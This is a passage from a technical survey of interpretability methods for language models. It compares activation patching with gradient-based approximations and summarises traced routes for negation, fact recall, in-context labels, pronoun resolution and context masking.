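Restoring hidden states shows which token holds the information at each layer. The information is at "not" before layer 1 and at "?" from layer 1 on. As with probe accuracy, the layer where the restoration score rises matters more than the later layers where it stays high.

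In real models, restoring the final state at the last position always brings back the full clean answer, since the model computes its scores from that state alone. For this reason, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* calls the high effect in late layers at the last token natural. Restoring an earlier word's state usually has less effect in later layers, because later positions have already read the information they use from that word.

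Knockout shows when the information moves, so it has an effect only at layer 1, where "?" reads from "not". Geva and colleagues distinguish causal tracing, which checks where information is located, from knockout, which checks where it propagates. Their results for GPT-2 XL (48 layers) differ from those of Meng and colleagues but don't contradict them, because the information can be ready at the subject well before the last position reads it. Restoring the state at the subject's last token has its largest effect after layer 15, whereas blocking the edges from the last position to the subject does the most damage in the middle to upper layers.

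Restoring outputs also picks out layer 3, where the toy model turns the negation mark into points for "Paris". Replacing outputs with zero gives layer 2 a score as well, because layer 3 depends on layer 2's capital mark. But layer 2 does the same thing for both questions, so it isn't one of the layers that handle negation.

Several curves considered together can suggest a route through the model. In Gemma 3 12B (48 layers, counted from 0), the path from the negation to words such as "the capital of" has its largest effect in layers 8 to 11, and the path from those words to the last position peaks in layers 22 to 25. Yoon and colleagues take this as support for an indirect route, but they caution that it doesn't establish a unique sequence of steps. Each curve comes from a separate intervention, and the paths can interact later in the model.

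Zhang and colleagues point out that the computation needed to produce these curves grows in proportion to the number of sites tested. An eight-token prompt has 384 hidden states in a 48-layer model, so a complete grid takes 384 restored runs. With ten noise samples per prompt, as Meng and colleagues used, the grid takes 3,840 runs, not counting any tests of individual heads or neurons.

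## Can gradients replace interventions?

Patching needs a separate run for each site, so testing every neuron in a 48-layer model could take hundreds of thousands of runs. Gradients can estimate the effects with far less computation. One backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives the gradient of the output score with respect to every number in every layer. Each gradient gives the effect of a very small change to that number. Unlike direct logit attribution, it includes effects that pass through later layers. But a patch is rarely a small change, and gradient estimates can be badly wrong for large ones.

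### Three scores that use gradients

Write h for a hidden state in the current run, h′ for the same state in the paired run, and F for the output score, such as a logit difference. Two of the scores are simple products:

gradient times activation = h · ∂F/∂h

attribution patching = (h′ − h) · ∂F/∂h

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of activation patching. Gradient times activation, with its sign reversed, estimates the effect of setting the state to zero.

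Gradient times activation and attribution patching can give very different results. In the two-number example from the section on context mixing, the state at "?" is (4, 1) with "not" and (4, −1) with "now". Suppose the gradient of the score for "Paris" minus "Madrid" is (0.5, 1.5). Gradient times activation is then 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and more than half of it comes from the first number, which is the same for both questions. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the states, (0, −2), which gives 0 − 3 = −3 and includes only the part that depends on the negation.

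Layer conductance answers a different question. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from a baseline input, such as all-zero embeddings, and move it gradually to the real input as α goes from 0 to 1. The conductance of a hidden state adds up its gradient times its own movement along the way:

conductance = ∫ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂α) dα

Conductance divides the difference between the real output and the baseline output among the hidden states of a layer. The shares in every layer add up to that same difference, so a layer's total can't show how much it matters compared with other layers. Conductance also moves the whole input from the baseline to the real input, whereas a patch changes one state and leaves the rest of the input alone.

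In a test of an image classifier on 100 images, the effects of ablating single filters correlated at 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues expected this, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. The result is a reason not to treat conductance as an estimate of ablation effects, but it doesn't show that conductance fails to measure what it was designed to measure.

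### What each position contributes through each layer

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) used layer conductance to measure how much each input position contributes to the next-word prediction. They moved a ten-word window through eight texts, one word at a time, so that every word they counted appeared at all ten positions. This separates the effect of a position from the effect of the words that tend to appear there. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B.

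In early layers, the last two positions had about 30 to 40 percent of the conductance, compared with 20 percent under an even spread. Their share rose steadily with depth, until the final layer had nearly all of its conductance on the last token. The first two positions had more than 25 percent in the early layers of GPT-Neo and Llama-3, and less in later layers. Function words such as "the" had more of their conductance at recent positions than content words did, and less at the start of the window.

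The rising curve is better evidence that context moves to the last position than that deeper layers don't use distant words. Conductance is a property of the hidden state at a position, and by the later layers the state at the last position already contains information from earlier words. In the final layer, the model computes its scores from that state alone, so the other positions have no conductance.

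The curves also provide little information about any particular task, because they correlated above 0.99 across texts, including one whose words Rahimi and colleagues had shuffled. The researchers also rescaled the scores to sum to 1 within each layer, so the scores can be used to compare positions within a layer but not to compare layers.

### When a gradient saturates

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a sigmoid turns it into the probability of the right answer. That probability is 0.98 in the clean run and 0.50 in the corrupted run, so patching the activation changes it by 0.48.

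At the clean point, the sigmoid is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.018, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 4 × 0.018 = 0.07. At the corrupted point, the slope is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.0. The first estimate is about a seventh of the true effect and the second is twice the true effect, although the neuron and the patch are the same.

Using the logit difference as the output score would fix this example by removing the sigmoid from the calculation. The softmax in attention, the normalisation steps and the activation functions in later MLP steps would remain, and they can all make the response nonlinear in a similar way.

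Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), replace the single slope with an average along the path between the two points. The original version works on the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, with α from 0 to 1

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance is the same calculation applied to a hidden layer, along the path its states take as the input changes. For the neuron above, two points are enough. The slopes at 1 and 3 are 0.197 and 0.045, and multiplying each by a step of 2 gives 0.39 + 0.09 = 0.48.

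Another repair keeps one starting point but also uses the curvature there, which is the rate at which the slope itself changes. With δ for h′ − h and H for the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

δ · ∂F/∂h + ½ δᵀHδ

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute the second term with a Hessian-vector product, which needs one more backward pass. They also split large patches into several steps and correct each one. The size of the estimated effect in the sigmoid example then depends on the method and the starting point:

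| Method | From the clean run | From the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Attribution patching | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Second-order correction, two steps | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients, two points | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The one-step correction does nothing from the corrupted run because the sigmoid has no curvature at 0. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score for flagging bad estimates, which divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the first estimate. At the clean point the score is 1.9, far above their threshold of 0.3. At the corrupted point it is 0, so the estimate is not flagged even though it is twice the true effect. In Pythia-410M (24 layers), the threshold caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were that bad.

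### The second-order correction in real models

Zhang and Wang compared these methods with exact patching in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the recipient task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". In the fact task, the corrupted prompt has a random token in one position.

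| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

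The correction works well on the recipient task in GPT-2 and Llama, but a single step more than doubles the error in Pythia because the patches there are too large for it. On facts, no method comes close to the exact effects. Integrated gradients along one component's patch must give the exact effect with enough steps, so either ten steps were far too few here or the errors have another source.

A bigger problem is that both repairs need at least one backward pass for each head, while patching a head exactly needs one forward pass, which takes less compute. Correcting a single head this way therefore seems to save nothing over patching it. Zhang and Wang's more useful result may be their diagnosis that the error comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and hardly at all from the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. The two kinds of curvature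 had a correlation of only 0.04, and a correction based on the neuron alone produced errors above 750 percent.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all sites together, the same as attribution patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of the backward pass. Like direct logit attribution, RelP treats the scaling in normalisation as a constant. The activation function GELU multiplies its input z by a factor that depends on z, and RelP treats this factor as a constant too. Where a model multiplies two signals together, RelP gives each half the credit. It then multiplies h′ − h by the resulting coefficients instead of by the gradient.

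They compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the recipient task. Each cell gives the correlation with exact patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
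| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP is clearly better for nearly the same compute, and the gain on MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models is very large. The results are less convincing in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where even RelP leaves much of the variation unexplained. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method could score 0.99 while underestimating every effect by half. The comparison covers only one task, so it doesn't test RelP on facts, where the second-order correction did poorly.

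### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Agreement with exact patching isn't the only way to judge these methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, test whether the components with the highest scores can carry out the task together. They keep a small share of the model's edges, meaning connections between components, and give all the others their values from a paired prompt. With m for the logit difference, the faithfulness of the kept part is

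f = (m(kept part) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

They repeat this for shares from 0.1 to 100 percent. One summary score is the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. These are some of the results:

| Method | GPT-2 small, recipient | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, recipient | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
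| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The version with integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark. It moves the input from one prompt to the other in five steps and computes the gradients of all edges at each step, so it avoids the separate passes for each component that make Zhang and Wang's version compute-intensive. Ferrando and Voita's Information Flow Routes, which use no paired prompt, usually beat random scores but did worse than the gradient methods.

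Exact patching scores lower than its own approximation, which may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow. It also scores lower because it measures one edge at a time, while the benchmark replaces many edges together, so it can miss edges that compensate for each other. The ranking therefore shows which methods find a good set of components, not which ones best estimate the effect of a single patch. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a follow-up competition, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

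### Learning the mask

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains its scores directly for this kind of test. At each training step, the method draws a random budget k and turns the components' current scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with a mask value of 0.7 gets 70 percent of its current value and 30 percent of its value from the paired prompt. The method then measures how well the model still gives the original answer and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Because k keeps changing, the same scores have to work for both small and large sets of components, with each small set nested in the larger ones.

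It leads the benchmark's public ranking with 5.6 points, against 1.95 for the next entry. This ranking uses the area under the faithfulness curve, so an average far above 1 means the selected parts favour the right answer by a much wider margin than the full model does. Such parts are useful for finding components that help, but they don't faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this and add a measure that rewards small sets that still favour the right answer. On that measure, their standard version sometimes scores slightly below integrated gradients.

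Exact patching of single components also served as a baseline. Its ranking of components was close to that of the learned masks. The weaker gradient methods differed from both in how they ranked MLP blocks, but not attention heads.

### Where the errors are

This fits the RelP results, where attribution patching was usually worse for MLP outputs and the residual stream than for attention outputs. In GPT-2 small, it does poorly on the first MLP step (layer 0 of 12), which acts almost like a second embedding table. It can also be inaccurate for attention. One head in layer 4 has the seventh-largest true effect on the recipient task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

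The errors are concentrated at different depths in different models. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's reliability score mainly flagged attention heads in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which also handle the recipient task. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from images and text. In one of them, π0.5, attribution patching followed exact patching fairly well in early layers for most kinds of changed instruction, but increasingly underestimated the effects in later layers. For changes of direction, it predicted a large positive effect when the true effect was negative. Across all the measured effects in this model, the correlation between the two methods' results was 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. An error that grows with depth is particularly harmful for localisation because it can move the peak of a layer curve.

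The errors have some structure, which makes them easier to correct. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the error in GPT-2, and that the errors on one prompt often had the same sign. The paper's method patches a small, varied sample of components exactly and adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements for each layer's 14,336 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26 percent lower than when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates.

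Zhang and colleagues also tried reusing corrections from earlier prompts. On facts, this reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent, but on the recipient task in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52 percent. The sample has to be representative, but theirs favoured components with large estimates.

Exact patching is often practical for whole layers. Restoring the hidden state at one position after each layer of a 48-layer model takes 48 runs, so gradients save the most compute when the search extends to thousands of heads and neurons.

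## What route does context take in tasks that have been traced?

Researchers have traced the whole route for a few tasks, from the relevant word to the position where the model gives its answer. In the best-studied cases, much of the information moves first to the positions of other words, and from there to the answer's position, often many layers later.

### How "not" reaches the answer

Yoon and colleagues give the fullest account of negation, mainly in Gemma 3 12B (48 layers, counted from 0). They separate words that indicate the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", from words that identify the specific answer, such as "Spain". They then patch each path from "not" to another group of words, and from each group to the last position.

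The paper's score, the shift, works like the scaled effect in causal tracing. It is the share of the gap between the negated and the ordinary question that a patch closes. The gap is the difference in g, the log-probability of the negated answer ("Paris") minus that of the original answer ("Madrid"). If g is 2 with "not" and −4 without it, the gap is 6, so a patch that lowers g from 2 to 1.1 has a shift of 0.9 / 6, or 15 percent. The table shows the largest shift for four paths, averaged over six benchmarks. In all 1,540 question pairs, the model had given a suitable alternative.

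| Path | Layers with the largest effect (of 48) | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| "the capital of" to the last position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Remaining words to the last position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| "Spain" to the last position | 28–31 | 15.6% |

The direct path from "not" to the last position reached only 1.3 percent, which is consistent with an indirect route through "the capital of". But the remaining words affect the last position as much as "the capital of" does, so the route isn't narrow.

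On the path from "Spain", by contrast, most of the effect came from the attention weights when Yoon and colleagues patched weights and value vectors separately. In a negated question, the last position attends less to "Spain", but the information available at "Spain" changes little. Flow-tracking methods that hold attention weights fixed miss this kind of influence.

The information that reaches the last position could already specify "Paris", or it could just mark the question as negated. To find out which, Yoon and colleagues measured how "not" changed the hidden state there. The changes were closely aligned across questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean at layer 22. If they specified the new answers, they should have pointed in different directions for questions with different answers.

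They then subtracted this mean change, which they call the negation signal, from the state at the last position. Doing this at layer 24 raised the share of cases in which the model gave its original answer from 4.6 to 41.8 percent. The highest share they report is 48.6 percent. Removing the signal at layer 24 moved g only about a quarter of the way back on average, so the common direction seems to account for only part of the effect.

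Later layers turn the signal into a different answer. Some heads attend less to words like "Spain". One head in layer 31 gave such words 36.3 percent of its attention in ordinary questions and 8.6 percent in successfully negated ones. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports city names in general. Certain MLP neurons then promote particular answers, such as "Paris", largely regardless of which answer the question rules out.

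Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the signal works through these components. On 612 factual questions, removing the signal brought back the original answer in 56.6 percent of cases. When they removed it again but held a small set of later heads and neurons at their normal values for the negated question, the share fell to 17.4 percent. Holding randomly chosen components instead left the share close to 56.6 percent. This is stronger evidence for a sequence of steps than two separate layer curves would be.

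### Does the same route appear in other models?

The results for removing the signal vary a lot between models:

| Model | Layer (counted from 0) | Original answer, signal kept | Original answer, signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 of 34 | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 of 48 | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 of 32 | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24 of 32 | 1.1% | 11.6% |

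Layer 24 was probably too late for Llama. In a sweep over all its layers, the effect was largest at layer 13. In the follow-up on factual questions, removing the signal at layer 14 shifted g by 21 percent. In Qwen, the shift was only 5 percent, even at layer 16. A single direction at the last position therefore explains much less of Qwen's behaviour than Gemma's.

*How Language Models Process Negation* describes a similar indirect route in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (32 layers each), but differs on what reaches the last position. For prompts of the form "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", it reports that attention in the middle layers brings the last position a vector that already represents the negated concept. Read with the logit lens, the attention outputs promoted words that fit this concept, such as "solid" for "not gas", in more than 80 percent of examples. They also suppressed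 the original concept, but less strongly.

Differences between the prompts may explain part of this disagreement. "Not gas" leaves a couple of obvious alternatives, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities. It is also possible that a general mark for negation arrives together with information specific to the question. The measurements are compatible with this, because a change with a cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean still has a part perpendicular to the mean that is about half as long as the whole change.

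The two papers also explain failures differently. Yoon and colleagues find that when the model wrongly repeats its answer, the mechanism is active but too weak. In those cases, the layer-31 head still gave 17.2 percent of its attention to the words that identify the original answer. Doubling the changes that negation causes in 256 neurons stopped the repetition in about 41 percent of failures.

*How Language Models Process Negation* instead attributes errors on negated prompts to attention in later layers, which promotes familiar associations, such as "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The paper restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards so that each position could read only from itself and the first token. With the best choice of layer, which was always in the upper half of the model, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama and from 45.2 to 65.9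 percent in Mistral. Both explanations can be right, because the final scores are sums and the answer can change either when the terms supporting negation grow or when the terms opposing it disappear.

### How a model recalls a fact

The best-known route for factual recall comes from older models. Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple". They describe three steps.

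**The subject's last token gathers information about the subject.** Using the logit lens, Geva and colleagues took the top 50 words at this position and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing the early MLP outputs at this position lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88 percent on average, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 percent. The information therefore comes mostly from the model's weights, not from other words in the prompt.

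**The last position reads the relation.** Blocking its attention to the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent. This effect peaked in earlier layers than that of blocking the subject. As with the subject, some of the drop comes from blocking the first position. In GPT-J, blocking these words in layers 5 to 20 lowered the probability by about 20 percent with the first position included, but by less than 5 percent without it.

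**The last position reads the answer from the subject.** In 68.2 percent of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7 percent in GPT-J, the logit lens showed the final answer as the top word of at least one attention output at the last position. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject, so the heads weren't just copying the subject's top word. Replacing the subject's states with versions from earlier layers cut this extraction by up to half, so the extraction depends on the information gathered in the first step.

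Some heads seem to store part of the fact themselves. In 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone link a piece of the subject to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". These heads were mostly in layers 24 to 45.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* re-examined the first step in 17 models. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 3.2 1B (16 layers), restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect, consistent with earlier work. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size (28 layers each), restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect, mostly around the fourth layer.

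These two results show that a subject's last token can matter in several models even though different components build its state. They don't show that this difference is widespread, because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen. The experiments focus on the subject's last token, so they don't show whether the last position reads the subject at a similar depth in all these models.

### Recalling or guessing

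A model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. For example, it may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined the 1,209 prompts that earlier studies had used for GPT-2 XL. The model could probably answer 510 of them from cues like this, and 365 involved facts that were probably too obscure for it to have memorised.

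They then built a set of prompts for each of four situations. For exact recall, the model had to give the correct answer consistently across paraphrases, the fact had to be well known, and the prompt had to contain no obvious cue. The heuristics set used invented people, about whom the model can't have memorised anything. In the guessing set, the model's answers were of the right kind but changed between paraphrases. The fourth set was ordinary text whose next word isn't a fact.

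Attention knockout on GPT-2 XL gave a different pattern for each set. The table shows roughly how much the probability of the model's prediction fell at most:

| Situation | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | little or no fall | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

The last position relies heavily on the subject when the model recalls a fact, and more on the rest of the prompt when it guesses. Geva and colleagues had found large effects for both the subject and the rest of the prompt. Saynova and colleagues suggest that this result is an average over recall and guesswork.

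Averaging causal tracing results can also hide differences between prompts. In experiments by Saynova and colleagues, only exact recall produced a clear peak at the middle-layer MLP steps of the subject's last token. But the average over a roughly equal mix of recall, heuristics and guesswork also showed this peak, even though only about a third of the prompts involved exact recall. The results for Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and 13B (40 layers) support the same conclusions.

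An average layer curve can therefore describe a process that most of the examples don't share. The sets aren't perfectly clean, since results within a set still depended on how probable the model's prediction was, and some name-based cues got past the filters. But the sets differ enough that selecting prompts only by whether the answer is correct seems clearly inadequate for tracing recall.

### How worked examples influence a label

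A prompt can show a model how to classify text by giving it a few examples, such as one film review labelled "Positive" and another labelled "Negative", followed by a new review. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that information from the examples moves to the label words in early layers, and from there to the last position in later layers.

They first scored every attention edge by multiplying its weight by the gradient of the loss, L, with respect to that weight. For the edge by which position i reads from position j in one layer, the score is

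I(i, j) = |Σ aᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂aᵢⱼ|, summed over heads

If one head has a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of −2, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 3, the score is |−0.8 + 0.3|, or 0.5. Wang and colleagues then averaged the scores over three groups of edges:

- S_wp covers edges by which label words read from the text before them.
- S_pq covers edges by which the last position reads from label words.
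- S_ww covers all other edges.

In GPT-2 XL (48 layers), S_wp was high and S_pq low in early layers, while S_pq dominated in later ones. Both were usually higher than S_ww. But these are averages per edge, so a high S_pq doesn't mean that most of the information in the layer takes this path. With two labels and one example of each, for instance, S_pq covers just two edges.

Wang and colleagues tested the first half of their proposal by setting the label words' attention to all earlier words to zero in either the first or the last five layers. They ran the test on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with 1,000 test inputs for each of four classification tasks. Blocking this attention in the first five layers often changed the label the model predicted and its top five predicted words. Blocking it in the last five layers had little effect, as did isolating randomly chosen non-label words.

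One of their examples suggests what the early layers contribute. The model had to choose a topic for a news story, and its top predictions normally included "World", "Technology" and "Politics". When the label words were isolated in the first five layers, "World" was still the most probable of the permitted labels, but the top five predictions were now tokens like "The" and a line break. The model seems to have lost the information that the prompt called for a topic, so label words may carry information about the format of the task as well as about the individual classes.

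The evidence for the second half is partly correlational. In later layers, the last position's attention to the different label words predicted the model's choice of label with an AUC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't show that attention caused the choice, because the model could have started to favour a label before it attended to the matching word.

Wang and colleagues got better evidence from a compression experiment, in which they removed the examples and kept only the stored hidden states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:". They then measured how often the model chose the same label as it did with the full prompt.

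| What the model receives in place of the examples | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| States of label and formatting words | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| States of formatting words and random other words | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, with the best of 20 random choices | 57.5% | 71.1% |
| Only the text of the label and formatting words | 51.1% | 53.5% |

The label words' states hold information that the bare words don't, but they weren't enough on their own. When Wang and colleagues left out the formatting words, the model favoured common words like "the" over any label.

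GPT-2 XL was also a weak classifier, averaging 52 percent accuracy on the full prompts. The tests were repeated on a stronger model, LLaMA-33B (60 layers), with eight examples per class and the labels "Positive" and "Negative" replaced by "A" and "B". LLaMA-33B reached 83 percent accuracy, and its blocking results and attention pattern were similar to GPT-2 XL's. The route therefore doesn't seem to depend on the ordinary meaning of the label words.

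### How one word decides a pronoun

In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but if the last word is changed to "available", it refers to George. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) traced how the last word affects this choice in ALBERT-xxlarge, a masked model with 12 layers (counted from 0). They blanked out the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the two names in its place.

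Yamakoshi and colleagues built 200 pairs of such sentences. ALBERT got both sentences right in only 31.5 percent of the pairs. The main layer analysis covers the 58 of those pairs that it also got right in a grammatical control. For each layer and word, they swapped the hidden state with the one from the paired sentence and measured the change in the odds of the right name.

Swapping the state at "successful" had a large effect in early layers, but the effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps at words other than the names and the blank began to matter at layer 7. In the example sentence, these effects appeared at "tried to call" and at the comma, which may collect information about the whole phrase. Swaps at the names began to matter at layer 9.

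Individual heads appear to connect these positions. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so head 8 in one layer is the same as head 8 in another. Heads 8 and 11 carry information from the deciding word to neutral words, and heads 45 and 53 bring it to the two names. In the last layer, head 60 at the blank attends to one of the names, and changes at the names affect which one.

The steps do not strictly follow the order in this summary. Swapping the state at the blank had a significant effect from layer 6, earlier than swaps at the neutral words or the names did. Head 8 was still reading from the deciding word at layer 10, after head 45 had begun to change the names at layer 8. Some information probably reaches the blank by an earlier route, and the single chain described here may combine several routes that differ between sentences.

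The grammatical control is the most informative part of the study. In "They tried to call George but ___ weren't", the verb form alone shows that the answer is "They". Information went mostly straight from the verb to the blank, and from about layer 7, swaps at the blank had a larger effect than swaps anywhere else. In a second control, which replaced the deciding word with a synonym, the swaps had no significant effect, as expected.

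Yamakoshi and colleagues found similar layer patterns in the largest RoBERTa model but not in smaller models. Their experiments, like others that change one site at a time, can miss heads that substitute for one another.

This exact route can't exist in the decoder models most people use today, because information can't move from a later word like "successful" back to "Paul" and "George". A decoder would have to combine the information at "successful" or a later word.

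### Direct and indirect routes

The routes may be indirect because some words don't help with the answer until the model has combined them with others. "Not" doesn't rule anything out until it applies to "the capital of Spain", and "successful" favours Paul only because he was the one who tried to call. A plural verb, by contrast, is useful by itself. The pronoun study supports this explanation because its two conditions use nearly the same sentences with different kinds of cue, but it is only one comparison, on a small set of sentences in an old model.

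Fact recall fits the explanation less well. The intermediate stop is the last token of the subject, and in GPT-2 XL the early MLP steps there mainly add stored knowledge. In fact recall, the last position often receives the answer, so the answer appears in the same layer where the information arrives. But in Gemma's handling of negation, the last position first receives a fairly general signal, which heads and neurons in later layers turn into an answer.

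Yoon and colleagues patched the two halves of the negation route separately, so their curves don't prove that the same information travels along both. A stricter experiment would replace what "the capital of" reads from "not" in layers 8 to 11, while holding fixed what the last position reads from "the capital of" in layers 22 to 25. If the replacement then no longer had an effect, the information must have passed through the second half.

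## After which layer is the context no longer needed?

Tracing a whole route takes many separate interventions. A cruder experiment is to stop the model from reading the context from some layer upward and check whether it can still do the task. Repeating this for every starting layer shows the depth after which the model no longer needs to read the context.

### Masking the context from a layer upward

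Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, applied this to translation and code generation. A typical prompt contains five English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. The only labels are "Q:" and "A:", so the model has to work out the task from the examples. For each layer j, the procedure is:

1. Run the layers below j as usual.
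2. From layer j to the last layer, block all attention to the examples, as in attention knockout.
3. Let the model write its translation, and score its overlap with a reference translation.

Because the block always extends to the top of the model, the model can't make up for the loss by reading the examples in a later layer. Moving the start of the block upward gives a curve with three parts. The score is close to zero at first, then rises steeply over a few middle layers, and finally levels off near the score of the unmasked model. The plateau starts at different depths in different models:

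| Model | Task | Plateau starts around layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (32 layers) | Translation, English and French | 25 |
| BLOOM 3B (30 layers) | Translation, English and French | 15–20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | English to French | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | French to English | 13 |
| StarCoder2-3B | Code generation | 19 |
| StarCoder2-7B | Code generation | 20–23 |

The paper lists StarCoder2 as having 30 layers but doesn't specify which size of the model it means. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B levelled off at about the same layers as the base version. In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the number of examples hardly affected where the plateau started. But the steep rise seems to require a model that is good at the task, since Llama 2 7B, which was poor at writing code, improved only gradually as the block moved up.

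Sia and colleagues also masked the sentence to be translated. In the Llama 3.1 models, the score then started to rise at a much later layer and often levelled off only a few layers before the end. So these models need access to the sentence for many more layers than they need access to the examples. The context has no single cut-off layer, because information about the task and information about its input can arrive at different depths.

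There is a practical benefit as well. If a model with n layers needs its k examples only up to layer r, it can skip roughly this share of the processing:

(n − r)/n × k/(k + 1)

For Llama 3.1 8B with r = 14 and five examples, that is 18/32 × 5/6, or 47 percent.

### What the plateau can't show

If a model still translates well when the block starts at layer 17, the positions after the examples must contain enough information about the task by the end of layer 16. This result doesn't show which layer put it there. For example, one six-layer model might read the task from the examples in layer 4. Another might read half of what it needs in layer 2 and the other half in layer 4. A third might read everything in layer 2 and again in layer 4, so either reading is enough.

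| Block starts at layer (of 6) | Reads once, in layer 4 | Needs both layers 2 and 4 | Needs either layer 2 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | fails | fails | fails |
| 3 or 4 | fails | fails | works |
| 5 or 6 | works | works | works |

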